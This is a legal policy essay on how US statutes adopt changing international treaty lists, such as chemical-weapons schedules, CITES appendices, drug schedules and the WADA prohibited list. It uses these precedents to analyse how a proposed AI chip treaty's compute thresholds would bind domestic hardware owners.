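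The frozen lists also leave the status of some Novichoks unclear. The statute's Schedule 2 includes chemicals in which a phosphorus atom carries one methyl, ethyl or propyl group and no further carbon atoms, "except for those listed in Schedule 1". Some Novichoks fit that description. If "Schedule 1" means the statute's own list, these Novichoks are Schedule 2 agents in American law, although the treaty now puts them in Schedule 1. If it means the treaty's current list, they are no longer in the statute's Schedule 2 but aren't in its Schedule 1 either. Congress can't have intended either result. Mismatches between a copied list and a treaty that can change are hard to foresee, especially when one entry depends on another.

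### What an owner could argue after *Loper Bright*

Commerce's general power comes from section 6711(e) of the U.S. Code, which authorizes the President to carry out "the provisions of this chapter and the Convention" and to choose which agencies will issue and revise the regulations. In 1999, President Clinton used Executive Order 13128 to direct the State and Commerce Departments to issue whatever regulations were necessary to implement the Act and American obligations under Article VI, the Convention's article on industry. The Secretary of State must report to Congress on the regulations.

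The government's best argument rests on the words "and the Convention." If Congress had authorized regulations to implement only the statute, an agency would have trouble regulating a chemical outside the statutory lists. By naming the Convention separately, Congress seems to have covered obligations that the statute doesn't spell out. The regulations rely on this reading. As of June 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)* defined the schedules as the lists "contained in the CWC" and directed companies to the supplements where the bureau prints them.

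Until 2024, that might have settled the matter, because courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still find an agency's view persuasive. If Congress has given an agency discretion, the court must identify the limits of that discretion and check that the agency stayed within them.

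An owner who wanted to challenge the 2021 rule would have three main arguments. First, Congress wrote closed lists, beginning "means any of the following", and a general power to implement a treaty shouldn't let an official add to them. Second, the Act defines the Convention as the treaty "opened for signature on January 13, 1993", which could mean the treaty with its schedules as they stood on that date. Third, the Supreme Court has already refused to apply the Act as broadly as its words allow. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), it held that the criminal ban didn't cover a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's property, even though the chemicals met the Act's definition of a toxic chemical.

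I don't think any of these wins outright.

The closed lists define the term "Schedule 1 chemical agent", which the reporting provision doesn't use. The 1993 text already contained the procedure for changing the schedules, so a substance added under that procedure is "subject to the Convention" in a fairly ordinary sense. *Bond* rested largely on the Court's reluctance to let a federal statute take over the policing of local crime, which has little to do with declaring stocks of a nerve agent.

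Commerce's statement that it had no discretion complicates its defence, though, because the department can't easily ask a court to respect its use of discretion. It would have to win on the plain meaning of the statute, by showing that Congress chose to follow the treaty list as it changed. The government would probably succeed on declarations and reports. It would have a weaker case if an owner refused entry and contested a warrant, because the warrant provision does use the terms whose definitions are fixed in the statute.

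In *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006), the Bureau of Industry and Security relied on the Act for declarations and inspections, but on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for limits on imports. The latter lets the President restrict foreign transactions during a declared national emergency, so it would be little help against a university that has no foreign dealings and whose chips are already in the United States.

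### A percentage that Commerce could not lower

A less famous change is a closer match for a chip threshold, because it concerned a number. Companies often handle scheduled chemicals in mixtures. The Convention generally doesn't require declarations for mixtures with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 chemical, but it left the parties to decide what counts as low. Before they had decided, Congress set its own limits in Section 6742 of the U.S. Code, also enacted in 1998. Under that section, nobody has to report a substance, or accept a routine inspection of it, if it contains less than 10% of a Schedule 2 chemical. For Schedule 3 chemicals the limit is 80%.

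The parties adopted guidelines for the three Schedule 2A chemicals in decision C-14/DEC.4, at a session that ended on 4 December 2009. A mixture is exempt if it contains 1% or less of the chemical. A mixture with between 1% and 10% is exempt only if the plant's annual amount of the chemical stays below a verification threshold, which is ten times the amount that normally triggers a declaration.

Commerce's regulations at the time counted only mixtures of 30% or more. The department lowered the figure to 10% on 3 July 2023, more than thirteen and a half years after the decision, in a Federal Register rule also titled *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*. The department described the change as consistent with the guidelines "subject to the constraint" of the 10% limit in the Act. Congress had prohibited it from going down to 1%.

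If a plant produces 1,500 kilograms of PFIB, a toxic by-product of making certain fluorine compounds, in a mixture with a concentration of 8%, the guidelines call for a declaration. The amount exceeds the verification threshold of 1,000 kilograms, which is ten times the declaration threshold of 100 kilograms. Under US law, the plant declares nothing because it counts production at concentrations below 10% as zero. The rule gives a similar example of 130 kilograms at 8%, but the guidelines would exempt that amount too, so the example doesn't show the conflict.

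Commerce expected few if any new reports, since two of the three chemicals were already subject to military export controls and producers of the third already faced inspections for other reasons. These low stakes may explain the delay better than any legal obstacle, because nothing in the Act had stopped Commerce from moving to 10% in 2010. When it did act, it waived public comment and the usual 30-day wait, partly so that the guidelines could take effect "without further delay".

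Commerce could work around the Act's fixed lists because Congress had put them in definitions that the reporting duty doesn't use, but it couldn't work around the fixed percentage, which is in a prohibition that applies "notwithstanding any other provision of this chapter". If a statute barred the government from regulating clusters of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer, that limit would work like the percentage, and no general power to implement the treaty would let an official lower that limit to 8.

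Chips also lack a safeguard that applies to chemicals. If the schedules miss a nerve agent, the ban on chemical weapons still covers it, because the substance is dangerous whether or not it is listed. Twelve H100s in a university room are not dangerous in that sense. Congress could separately ban the prohibited training runs themselves, whatever hardware they use, but a hardware threshold is meant to let inspectors act before they know what the owner is computing. If the threshold is out of date, nothing else in the statute lets them act that early.

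### Chip numbers in American bills

Members of Congress have tried to write chip performance thresholds into statute. The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal to make chip companies serve American customers before exporting advanced chips to countries such as China, used a TPP of 4,800 as one of its criteria for the most powerful chips. An H100 has a TPP more than three times that. The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final law that December. S. 4456, the 2026 export bill, would also set out which chips it covers.

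Both bills concern exports and individual chips, whereas the MIRI draft adds up the chips in a cluster. But the bills suggest that Congress is comfortable using TPP in legislation, and an implementing statute could easily define a covered cluster as one with more than 253,440 TPP.

Under that statute, the university laboratory could keep its 12 H100s where they are after the treaty body cut the threshold to 8, because 12 would still be below the statutory threshold. If Congress had also copied the reporting provision of the 1998 Act by requiring reports on any hardware "subject to the agreement", a regulator might be able to make the laboratory register its cluster. Ordering the laboratory to move the chips would require new legislation, and the United States would be in breach of the treaty until Congress passed it.

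## Statutes that refer to an outside list as amended

Congress could avoid the breach that a fixed definition causes by leaving the number out of the statute. The statute might instead forbid keeping a "covered chip cluster as defined in Article II of the agreement, as amended from time to time" outside a declared facility.

The last six words make this a *dynamic reference*. A *static reference* points to an outside text as it stood on a given date. Suppose the laboratory is in court over what it did on 1 March. Under a dynamic reference, the judge applies the edition in force on that day, even if Congress never read that edition and a newer one is in force by the day of the trial. If the reference were static, the judge would apply the edition from the date Congress named, however old it is.

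Congress sometimes uses static references to keep control over what its statutes mean. A 2024 sanctions law, now in the U.S. Code, defines "Government of Iran" by reference to a federal regulation "as such section was in effect on January 1, 2021". Without the date, officials might have been able to change the statute's reach by editing the regulation.

### Both kinds in the Clean Air Act

In 1990 Congress implemented the Montreal Protocol by adding provisions to the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution. The U.S. Code's *Stratospheric Ozone Protection* (2021) defines the Protocol to include "adjustments adopted by Parties thereto and amendments that have entered into force". This is a dynamic reference, so wherever the Act mentions the Protocol, it normally means the current version.

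The American definition counts adjustments once the parties have "adopted" them, but adjustments bind countries only months later. The 1995 cut in the hydrochlorofluorocarbon cap took effect eight months after the vote, so on a literal reading the definition included the cut eight months before it was binding.

The definition includes amendments that "have entered into force", but it doesn't specify for which countries. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added a family of refrigerants called hydrofluorocarbons, entered into force on 1 January 2019, but the United States didn't ratify it until October 2022. For almost four years, the definition literally covered an amendment that did not bind the United States. A court would probably have read the phrase as "have entered into force for the United States", but the question became much less important once Congress regulated those gases in a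 separate statute in 2020.

How much a dynamic definition matters depends on the provisions that use it. The Act fixes its production bans, with a table of percentages for each year and a final date for each class of gas. It refers to the Protocol mostly in instructions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which may grant various exceptions only as far as the Protocol allows. Under the broadest provision, section 7671m(b), the stricter rule governs if the Act and the Protocol conflict. But the Protocol caps a whole country's production and consumption, so a stricter cap doesn't set any one company's limit until the EPA divides up the total.

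One provision of the Act comes close to what a chip treaty would need. The Act measures each gas by its ozone-depletion potential, the damage it does compared with the same mass of a refrigerant called CFC-11. CFC-11 has a value of 1.0, much as an H100 counts as one H100-equivalent. If the Protocol gives a value for a gas, the EPA's value must be consistent with it. The EPA must also put any substance it finds to have a value of 0.2 or more in class I, the group with the earlier deadlines.

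Suppose the parties had voted in 1995 to raise the ozone-depletion value of HCFC-141b from 0.1, the figure Congress had listed, to 0.2. The EPA would have had to adopt a consistent value and move the gas into class I. If it had done so in 1996, production would have had to end by 1 January 2004 at the latest, because the Act allows at most seven years from the January after the listing. The vote could therefore have brought the American ban forward by 26 years from the original statutory deadline of 2030, although the EPA would still have issued a domestic rule first.

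Congress took the opposite approach to methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil before planting. The EPA had put it in class I in 1993, so under the same seven-year limit production had to stop by 1 January 2001. In 1997 the parties to the Protocol set an end date of 2005 for developed countries. As the D.C. Circuit recounted in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), Congress responded by amending the Clean Air Act. The amendment barred the EPA from ending production before 2005 and required a phaseout "in accordance with, but not more stringent than" the Protocol's schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998".

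That was the day the amendment became law, so Congress adopted only the schedule then in effect. If the parties had later moved the end date up to 2003, the EPA could not have followed them. If they had postponed it to 2008, the EPA would still have had to end production on the 1998 schedule, apart from any exemptions. But Congress tied the main exemption, for "critical uses", to the Protocol without a date, so that exemption could change with the treaty.

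The methyl bromide clause suggests that Congress restricts a dynamic reference once it matters to an organised group of Americans. Congress accepted the changing definition in 1990, and eight years later it fixed the terms of the one schedule that worried farmers. A legislature can do the same to a chip threshold, as long as it acts before the change it dislikes takes effect.

### Supplier-group lists in sanctions law

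The U.S. *Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000* refers to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's two lists, which do not bind governments. The Act required the President to report every six months on foreign persons who, according to credible information, had sent certain goods to Iran, including goods on those lists. It identifies the lists by document number "and subsequent revisions".

Congress later extended the Act to Syria and North Korea. In the U.S. Code (2022), the words "and subsequent revisions" still follow the references to the nuclear lists. The same words also follow the references to the annex of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal group of governments that restrict missile exports, and to the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar group for conventional arms and dual-use goods.

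The phrase "subsequent revisions" is missing from two other entries, which cover the Australia Group's chemical and biological lists and Schedules 1 and 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A lawyer for a sanctioned company could argue that Congress knew how to include later revisions and chose not to here. The government could answer that the phrase only makes sense after a dated edition, and these two entries have no date. The entries also use the present tense, describing items whose export "is controlled".

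American courts have a default rule for statutes that don't say which version of an outside text they mean. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court explained that a reference to a general body of law means that law as it stands when a question arises, while a reference to another statute by title or section number means the text as it stood when Congress enacted the reference. The rule developed from references to domestic law, so it is unclear how firmly judges would apply it to treaty lists. Still, a chip statute that cited "Article II of the agreement" without adding "as amended" would resemble a reference to a numbered section, and a court might freeze the threshold at 16. The same uncertainty applies to the undated references to the Annex on Chemicals in the 1998 implementing statute.

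The Iran Act allowed for later changes to the foreign lists it cited, but Congress specified fixed versions of two American documents. The 2000 text refers to the United States Munitions List, the government's catalogue of military goods, "as in effect on August 8, 1995", and to an executive order as it stood on January 1, 1999. Perhaps Congress worried more that a President would quietly weaken the sanctions than that dozens of governments would agree to lengthen a nuclear list.

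The burden falls on foreigners. On 22 January 2026 the government applied the Act's measures to six of them, including companies in China, Lebanon, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Imposition of Nonproliferation Measures Against Foreign Persons* (2026). For two years, American agencies generally may not buy from them, give them assistance or sell them arms, and exporters can't get new individual licences to send them controlled goods. These refusals to do business are serious commercial losses, but they don't involve prison sentences.

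The Act also covers unlisted goods that could make a material contribution to weapons of mass destruction or missiles, so the lists matter less than they seem to. The State Department applies this provision to items that fall just below a list's technical limits. In the 2000 text, the President was "authorized" but not required to impose the measures. A foreign person could also escape them if the President determined that the person had not knowingly made the transfer or that the goods had not materially contributed to a weapons programme. Because the President has so much discretion, a company has little to gain by arguing about which revision of a list applied.

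The Act covers transfers since 1999 of goods "listed on" the lists and their later revisions. If a company shipped a pump in 2018 and the suppliers added that kind of pump in 2019, it is unclear from the wording whether the pump counts. This ambiguity would be harder to tolerate in a criminal law. A chip statute with a dynamic reference would need to specify that the edition in force on the day of the conduct applies.

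### The missile annex and the American exporter

The Arms Export Control Act, which governs American arms sales, has a similar reference that can affect Americans. It defines the "MTCR Annex" as the guidelines and the equipment and technology annex of the Missile Technology Control Regime, "and any amendments thereto". It defines missile equipment by what the annex lists.

The annex has numerical thresholds, like a chip agreement. Its most restricted category covers complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. If the regime's members lowered the payload threshold from 500 to 400 kilograms, the Act's definition of "missile" would change too. But that definition also includes any other unmanned delivery system "of similar capability", so a system that could carry 490 kilograms might already be covered.

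Under the U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons*, foreign companies face sanctions if they "knowingly" trade in listed equipment in ways the Act describes. For Americans, the penalties in the U.S. Code (2009) included losing all government contracts and munitions export licences for at least two years if the item was in the most restricted category. The President could also pursue the Act's ordinary penalties, which can include prison for a wilful violation.

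However, the provision on American exporters applies only if they have also broken American export law or the regulations under it. The prohibition comes from domestic rules, and the annex helps determine how heavy the penalty is. An exporter who complies with every American regulation would not face these sanctions just because the regime's members amended the annex.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists take effect for American exporters in much the same way. The Commerce Department puts the group's dual-use items, such as certain machine tools and pressure gauges, on its Commerce Control List. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of reactors and other specifically nuclear equipment, and the Energy Department controls nuclear assistance and technology. Each agency writes the group's entries into its own regulations, so an exporter can read them without knowing that the group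 exists. This process causes delays, as with the June 2019 changes, which took four years to arrive.

The U.S. Code calls for security standards for exported nuclear material that in the Commission's judgment are "no less strict" than any international guidelines to which the United States subscribes. The guidelines set a minimum that can rise over time, but the Commission decides what meeting it requires. A chip law could similarly require a regulator to set a threshold no higher than the treaty's. Chip owners would then have to wait for the regulator to set that threshold.

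### Wildlife appendices and the rosewood guitar

The nearest American precedent for a changing list that directly binds private people involves the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES). This 1973 treaty restricts cross-border trade in the animals and plants listed in its three appendices. It bars most commercial trade in Appendix I species and generally requires an export permit for Appendix II species.

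The Endangered Species Act makes it unlawful for anyone under American jurisdiction to trade in specimens "contrary to the provisions of the Convention". It defines the Convention as the 1973 treaty "and the appendices thereto", again without "as amended". In practice, the Fish and Wildlife Service, the agency in charge, treats the current appendices as the law. Its regulations direct the public to the official list kept by the Convention's secretariat.

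The parties to CITES can amend Appendices I and II by a two-thirds vote, and a change normally takes effect 90 days after the meeting ends. At a meeting that closed on 4 October 2016, they added the whole rosewood genus *Dalbergia* to Appendix II, apart from species already in Appendix I. From 2 January 2017, an American company would have broken American law by shipping new guitars made with rosewood to customers abroad without CITES documents, even though Congress had not voted on rosewood. Three years later the parties exempted finished instruments, and the requirement ended, again without a vote in Congress.

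A dynamic reference can therefore work even when it applies to ordinary businesses and a knowing violation can bring up to a year in prison. Several features made the system tolerable. The government can use the 90 days to enter a reservation, which keeps a listing from binding the United States. If American delegates vote against a listing and the government then enters no reservation, the Act requires the Secretary of State to explain the decision to Congress. Businesses can use the same period to learn about a change and apply for permits.

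The rosewood listing also did not turn lawful owners into offenders. They could keep a rosewood guitar at home and play it without permission, because the Act prohibits possession only if someone traded the specimen in violation of the Convention. The laboratory with 12 H100s would have no such protection, because a statute implementing MIRI's draft would regulate keeping the hardware. None of the federal statutes above uses a moving list to regulate merely keeping an item. Their lists affect foreign companies, exporters, importers, or manufacturers who first receive instructions from the EPA.

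### Can someone be punished under a list that changed last week?

The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires laws to give people fair notice of what they forbid. Critics of dynamic references object that an owner could go to prison under wording that no American legislature wrote or newspaper printed. This objection combines several complaints, some of which have better legal answers than others.

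Vagueness is the easiest problem to deal with. A criminal law is void if ordinary people can't tell what it prohibits, or if it is so loose that the police can enforce it as they please. A threshold of "more than 8 H100-equivalents" is precise, even if the number used to be 16. The definition of the chips being counted is more open to challenge. MIRI's draft covers chips "designed primarily for AI computations", and a company with many video-game graphics cards might reasonably be unsure whether they are covered.

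The Constitution also forbids *ex post facto* laws, which punish people for acts that were lawful when they did them. The laboratory can't be prosecuted for keeping 12 chips on the day before the cut. But the ban doesn't protect it once the cut takes effect, because each day it keeps the chips after that is new conduct.

Publication is more difficult. In 1934 the government discovered that it had been prosecuting oil producers under a provision that an executive order had deleted by mistake a year earlier. The scandal helped persuade Congress to create the Federal Register in 1935. Under the Federal Register Act, a document that must be published there doesn't bind people who don't know about it until the government files it for public inspection. After publication, everyone is presumed to know about it. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court held Idaho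 farmers to a published insurance rule that they had never seen.

These protections cover documents from the President and federal agencies, and others that Congress specifically requires to be published. A decision by a foreign Director-General isn't automatically covered. If Congress simply referred to the treaty list as amended, the treaty body could change American duties without triggering the usual publication rules. An owner who never saw the decision would have to rely on the Constitution, which offers less certain protection.

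Federal agencies face a stricter rule. They often adopt outside documents, such as engineering standards, by naming them in a regulation instead of reprinting them. Under part 51 of Title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Director of the Federal Register must approve each document adopted this way, and the approval covers only one edition. An agency that wants to adopt a later edition has to amend its regulation.

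This rule doesn't bind Congress, which can write a dynamic reference into a statute, even one that defines a crime. Agencies face the stricter rule even on small technical matters because they have only the power that Congress gives them, and an agency that adopted every future edition would be passing that power to a private standards committee. The rule can leave regulations out of date. Federal workplace-safety regulations still cite some industry standards from the 1960s, because updating each reference takes a rulemaking. The same could happen to a chip regulation that incorporated one edition of a treaty annex.

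### What an owner has to know

People may not know about a change that affects them, even after it is published. Courts generally hold that ignorance of the law is no excuse, but they make exceptions, and whether they do can depend on a single word in the statute.

"Knowingly" usually means that the defendant knew the facts. In *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corporation* (1971), a company shipped acid without the "corrosive liquid" classification that a federal regulation required on the shipping papers. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors didn't need to prove the company knew about the regulation, partly because anyone who handles dangerous acid should expect it to be regulated. In *Liparota v. United States* (1985), by contrast, the Court required proof that a man who bought food stamps below face value knew the purchase was unauthorized, because a looser reading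 would have criminalized apparently innocent conduct.

To prove that a defendant acted "willfully," prosecutors must generally also show that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which law it broke. The table applies these terms to the laboratory on the first day the threshold is 8, before anyone there has heard that it was lowered.

| Wording of the offence | What prosecutors must prove | The laboratory on the first day |
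|---|---|---|
| No mental state | It kept more than 8 H100-equivalents outside a declared facility | In violation, unless a constitutional defence succeeds |
| "Knowingly" keeps a covered cluster | At least that it knew how many chips it had and how they were connected | Possibly guilty, depending on whether a court follows *International Minerals* or *Liparota* |
| "Willfully" keeps a covered cluster | Also that it knew keeping the cluster was unlawful | Not guilty |

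The middle row could be argued either way. It is normal for a university to own a cluster of H100s, which points towards *Liparota*. However, prosecutors would argue that once Congress had passed an AI treaty law, anyone with 12 advanced chips should expect regulation. Congress could prevent this argument by using the word "willfully" in the statute, but wilful offences are harder to prove, and an owner who wanted to evade the limit would have a reason to avoid learning what the law required.

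The Constitution also requires a minimum of notice. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Los Angeles woman who had failed to register with the police as a convicted felon. She had lived in the city for more than seven years and had no reason to suspect that she had to register. The Court stressed that her conduct was "wholly passive". The laboratory's case is similar because it has only kept hardware it already owned.

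*Lambert* may not help much, though. Courts have applied it narrowly, and they expect property owners to keep up with the law. In *Texaco v. Short* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld an Indiana statute that ended unused mineral rights unless the owner filed a claim. The state had to publish the law and give people a reasonable opportunity to learn about it and comply, and Indiana had allowed two years. It didn't have to notify each owner of the change. The laboratory may therefore have a stronger argument that it had no time to act than that nobody told it.

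### A crime tied to a doping list

Congress has already passed a criminal statute that depends on an international list, the *Rodchenkov Anti-Doping Act of 2019* (2020). The U.S. Code makes it a crime to "knowingly" carry out a scheme to influence a major international sports competition with a prohibited substance or method. The offence doesn't apply to athletes, so the defendants are coaches, doctors, suppliers and officials, who face up to ten years in prison.

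A defendant has to follow a chain of documents to find out whether a drug is a "prohibited substance". The U.S. Code (2023) gives the term the meaning it has in Article 2 of UNESCO's 2005 anti-doping convention. Article 2 refers to a list in the convention's Annex I. That list comes from the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), a Montreal-based foundation funded jointly by sports bodies and governments.

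WADA's *Prohibited List* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026, and WADA updates the list every year. Under Article 34 of the convention, governments have 45 days to object once UNESCO notifies them of WADA's changes. The changes are approved unless two thirds of the governments object, and they enter into force 45 days after a further notice. A government that doesn't accept a change can opt out of it.

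The Act doesn't include the words "as amended", so the reference isn't certain to be dynamic. A defendant could argue that Congress adopted the annex as it stood in December 2020, or even in 2008, when the United States ratified the convention. The better reading is probably that Congress adopted Article 2, which refers to an annex that governments designed to change every year. Another definition in the Act is also ambiguous. Congress defined the World Anti-Doping Code as the one "most recently adopted by WADA on March 5, 2003". "Most recently" suggests the current edition, but the date suggests the first one, and WADA had issued several others by 2020.

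The first person convicted under the Act was Eric Lira, a Texas naturopath who pleaded guilty in 2023 to supplying drugs to athletes before the Tokyo Olympics. The drugs included human growth hormone and erythropoietin, which increases the supply of red blood cells. Both had been banned in sport for decades, so the case did not test how the Act applies to a substance that WADA has only recently added to its list.

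In a case about a newer drug, a defendant might find it harder to argue vagueness than a chip owner would. Besides named drugs, WADA's list includes open categories, such as substances with similar effects to those it names and drugs that no health authority has approved for human treatment. But the Act covers only people who knowingly join a scheme to influence a competition. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court noted that a knowledge requirement can make up for some vagueness, particularly where the concern is fair notice. A laboratory that keeps its computers running when the definition changes could more credibly claim it had no warning than someone who secretly gives a sprinter an unapproved hormone before the Olympics.

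### The laboratory under an emergency change

The hardest case is the emergency power in MIRI's draft, which lets the Director-General change the size of a covered cluster immediately, for thirty days. If the American statute uses a dynamic reference and the Director-General cuts the threshold from 16 to 8, the threshold in American law also drops to 8 immediately.

A statute that refers to the treaty's hardware list "as amended" may not cover emergency changes to it. MIRI's draft agreement uses "amendment" for revisions to its main body, which the Executive Council makes by consensus, so an emergency order from the Director-General may not count as one. The Clean Air Act's definition of the Montreal Protocol includes both "adjustments" and "amendments", but the D.C. Circuit held in 2006 that a third kind of act, the parties' "decisions" on critical uses, was not law it could enforce. To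 make emergency changes bind hardware owners, Congress would have to name them in the statute.

If Congress did refer to the definition as amended, the laboratory would be 50% over the limit by Friday afternoon. It could comply fairly easily, if it knew, by moving four of its chips to a different building with no fast connection to the other eight. That might take a day or two and would leave exactly 8 H100-equivalents in the room, which is allowed because the definition covers only clusters above the limit. But if nobody at the university reads the Director-General's announcements, the violation could last the full thirty days.

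A violation could also remain punishable after the rule stops applying. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation* (1936), the Supreme Court allowed a prosecution for illegal arms sales to continue after the President had revoked the embargo, because the sales had taken place while it was in force. By the same reasoning, prosecutors could charge the laboratory in June for a cluster that was over the limit only in April.

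Defenders of dynamic references can answer the notice objection reasonably well for ordinary changes. Congress can provide that a change has no effect on private people until the government publishes it in the Federal Register. It can also delay the effect, as CITES does for 90 days. In December 2018, the federal firearms agency reclassified bump stocks, devices that make rifles fire faster, as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them. The Supreme Court later rejected the reclassification for reasons unrelated to notice. Congress can also limit criminal penalties to owners who know about the new threshold, with a warning or a civil fine for the rest.

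A waiting period doesn't work in an emergency. American agencies ordinarily wait at least 30 days after publishing a new rule before it takes effect. If Congress gave chip owners the same 30 days, an emergency cut would expire at about the time it began to bind the laboratory. Without the wait, the government could still publish the change the same day, but chip owners would have little opportunity to comply by Saturday with a notice that appeared in the Federal Register on Friday afternoon.

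Personal notice would be fairer. Federal law already allows an agency to enforce some unpublished rules against people who have "actual and timely notice" of them, and Congress could authorize officials to deliver an emergency order to each owner, with a few days to comply. But many of the owners would be hard to find. If the threshold fell from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, the government's register would list the owners of larger clusters, whom the change would barely affect. The newly covered owners, who have between 8 and 16, would have had no reason to register before the change.

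## Letting a domestic regulator update the list

Congress can avoid many of the notice problems of a dynamic reference by having a domestic official update the list by regulation. A treaty change then applies to chip owners only once the official issues a rule or order. The rule or order has an effective date and appears in the Federal Register, and owners can usually challenge it in court, but the official may issue it late or not at all.

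Congress can leave the official more or less choice:

| Form | What the statute might say | What the official decides |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to copy | The Secretary "shall adopt" the treaty's current threshold by rule | Only the timing, if the statute sets no deadline |
| Duty to act, with a choice of means | The Secretary "shall issue" the controls most appropriate to carry out the treaty | Which controls to use, as long as they satisfy the treaty |
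| Free power | The Secretary "may revise" the threshold after considering any treaty change | Whether to follow the treaty at all |

The US Commerce Department considered itself obliged to copy the Novichok additions to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules into its regulations, but still took seven months to do so. US drug law has a much longer record of regulators updating a list, and it applies even to people who only possess a listed substance.

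### When the United Nations lists a drug

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, from schedule I, the strictest, to schedule V. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024), the Attorney General can add a drug to a schedule by rule. The Attorney General ordinarily has to ask the Department of Health and Human Services for a scientific evaluation, make findings about the drug's potential for abuse, and offer a hearing. If the health department recommends against controlling the drug, the Attorney General can't control it. The Attorney General delegates this work to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

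Two United Nations treaties can require the United States to control a drug that it hasn't yet scheduled. For most narcotics, including opioids, the treaty is the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961. The World Health Organization recommends a listing, the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs votes on it, and the UN notifies governments. Section 811(d)(1) of the U.S. Code then provides that the Attorney General "shall issue an order" controlling the drug under the schedule "he deems most appropriate to carry out such obligations". The Attorney General must therefore control the drug but can choose the schedule, and doesn't need the health department's evaluation, the usual findings or a hearing.

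The provision covers obligations under treaties "in effect on October 27, 1970". That date fixes which treaties count, but DEA doesn't read it as freezing the drugs on their lists. A drug the Commission adds in 2025 qualifies because the obligation to control it comes from a treaty already in force in 1970. Congress could do the same for chips by naming one agreement and letting the obligations under it change.

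The Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971, which covers drugs such as hallucinogens and stimulants, came too late for that provision. Congress wrote a separate and more cautious procedure for it in 1978:

1. When the World Health Organization starts considering a drug, the State Department passes the notice to the health department, which publishes it and invites comments.
2. Before the Commission votes, the health department publishes a summary of the proposal, takes comments again and makes a recommendation. The American representative must follow that recommendation in the negotiations.
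3. If the Commission lists the drug, the health department consults the Attorney General and decides whether existing American controls already satisfy the treaty.
4. If they don't, and the health department agrees with the listing, it recommends that the Attorney General begin the ordinary scheduling process.
5. If the health department disagrees, it can ask the State Department to send the UN a notice of "qualified acceptance", which reduces what the treaty requires of the United States. It can also seek a review of the decision by the UN's Economic and Social Council.
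6. If the ordinary process will take longer than the treaty allows, the Attorney General must issue a temporary order placing the drug in schedule IV or V, whichever best meets the minimum obligation. A similar order follows a qualified acceptance.

Americans can therefore comment before the international vote, while their government can still influence the result. The health department can also disagree with the Commission without putting the country in breach, because the Attorney General must still impose the minimum controls. A chip statute could include both features, but the second works only if the treaty allows something like qualified acceptance, which MIRI's draft does not.

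### How much choice does the Attorney General have?

A treaty often leaves several ways to comply. The United States could satisfy the Single Convention's rules on some drugs by placing them in any of two or three American schedules. If the Attorney General can choose among those schedules without consulting anyone, a provision about treaty compliance gives that office broad power over drug policy.

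DEA claimed roughly that power in the 1970s, after the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML) petitioned the government in 1972 to decontrol marijuana or move it from schedule I to schedule V. DEA argued that because the Single Convention required some control over marijuana, the Attorney General could pick the schedule without involving the health department.

Judge Wright (1977), writing for a divided D.C. Circuit in *National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, rejected that argument. The court split the scheduling decision into two steps. The Attorney General first determines, as a legal matter, the least restrictive schedule that would satisfy the treaty, and medical evidence cannot justify a looser one. Whether to impose a stricter schedule is a medical and scientific question, so the Attorney General must follow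 the ordinary procedure and consult the health department.

The majority relied partly on the words "to carry out such obligations". Wright reasoned that Congress would have stopped at "most appropriate" if it had wanted to give the Attorney General unlimited discretion. The judges also noted that treaties covered the vast majority of drugs on the American schedules, so on DEA's reading the health department would have had no guaranteed role in scheduling most of the drugs that Congress had wanted it to evaluate.

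The court then determined the minimum control the treaties required for each substance. Cannabis and its resin had to stay in schedule II or higher, at least without extra regulations to fill the gaps in a lower schedule. Separated leaves could go as low as schedule V. The treaties of the time required no control of synthetic THC, a laboratory-made version of the plant's main intoxicant.

Half a century later, the government used the same provision to loosen controls on marijuana. In 2024 the Justice Department concluded that marijuana didn't have to be in schedule I or II, because regulations could fill a modest gap between a schedule's controls and those the Single Convention requires. The Acting Attorney General acted on that opinion on 28 April 2026 with an order. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) moved state-licensed medical marijuana and approved medicines containing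 marijuana to schedule III. It also required permits for importing and exporting them, because schedule III alone would not have met the treaty's requirements for imports and exports. The order took effect on the day of publication.

The Acting Attorney General found that several schedules would satisfy the treaty and used discretion to choose among them. A footnote criticises the 1977 court for relying on legislative history instead of the statute's plain text. This disagreement may not decide the case, because the government argues that the health department's 2023 recommendation of schedule III met any duty to consult the department.

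Opponents have challenged the order, but a federal appeals court refused in September to block it during the litigation (Angell 2026, *Federal Court Rejects Marijuana Opponents' Request To Block Trump's Rescheduling Move*). The case was still open in late November, when the challengers filed a brief (Angell 2026, *Marijuana Opponents Say Trump's 'Audacious' Rescheduling Move Is Illegal*).

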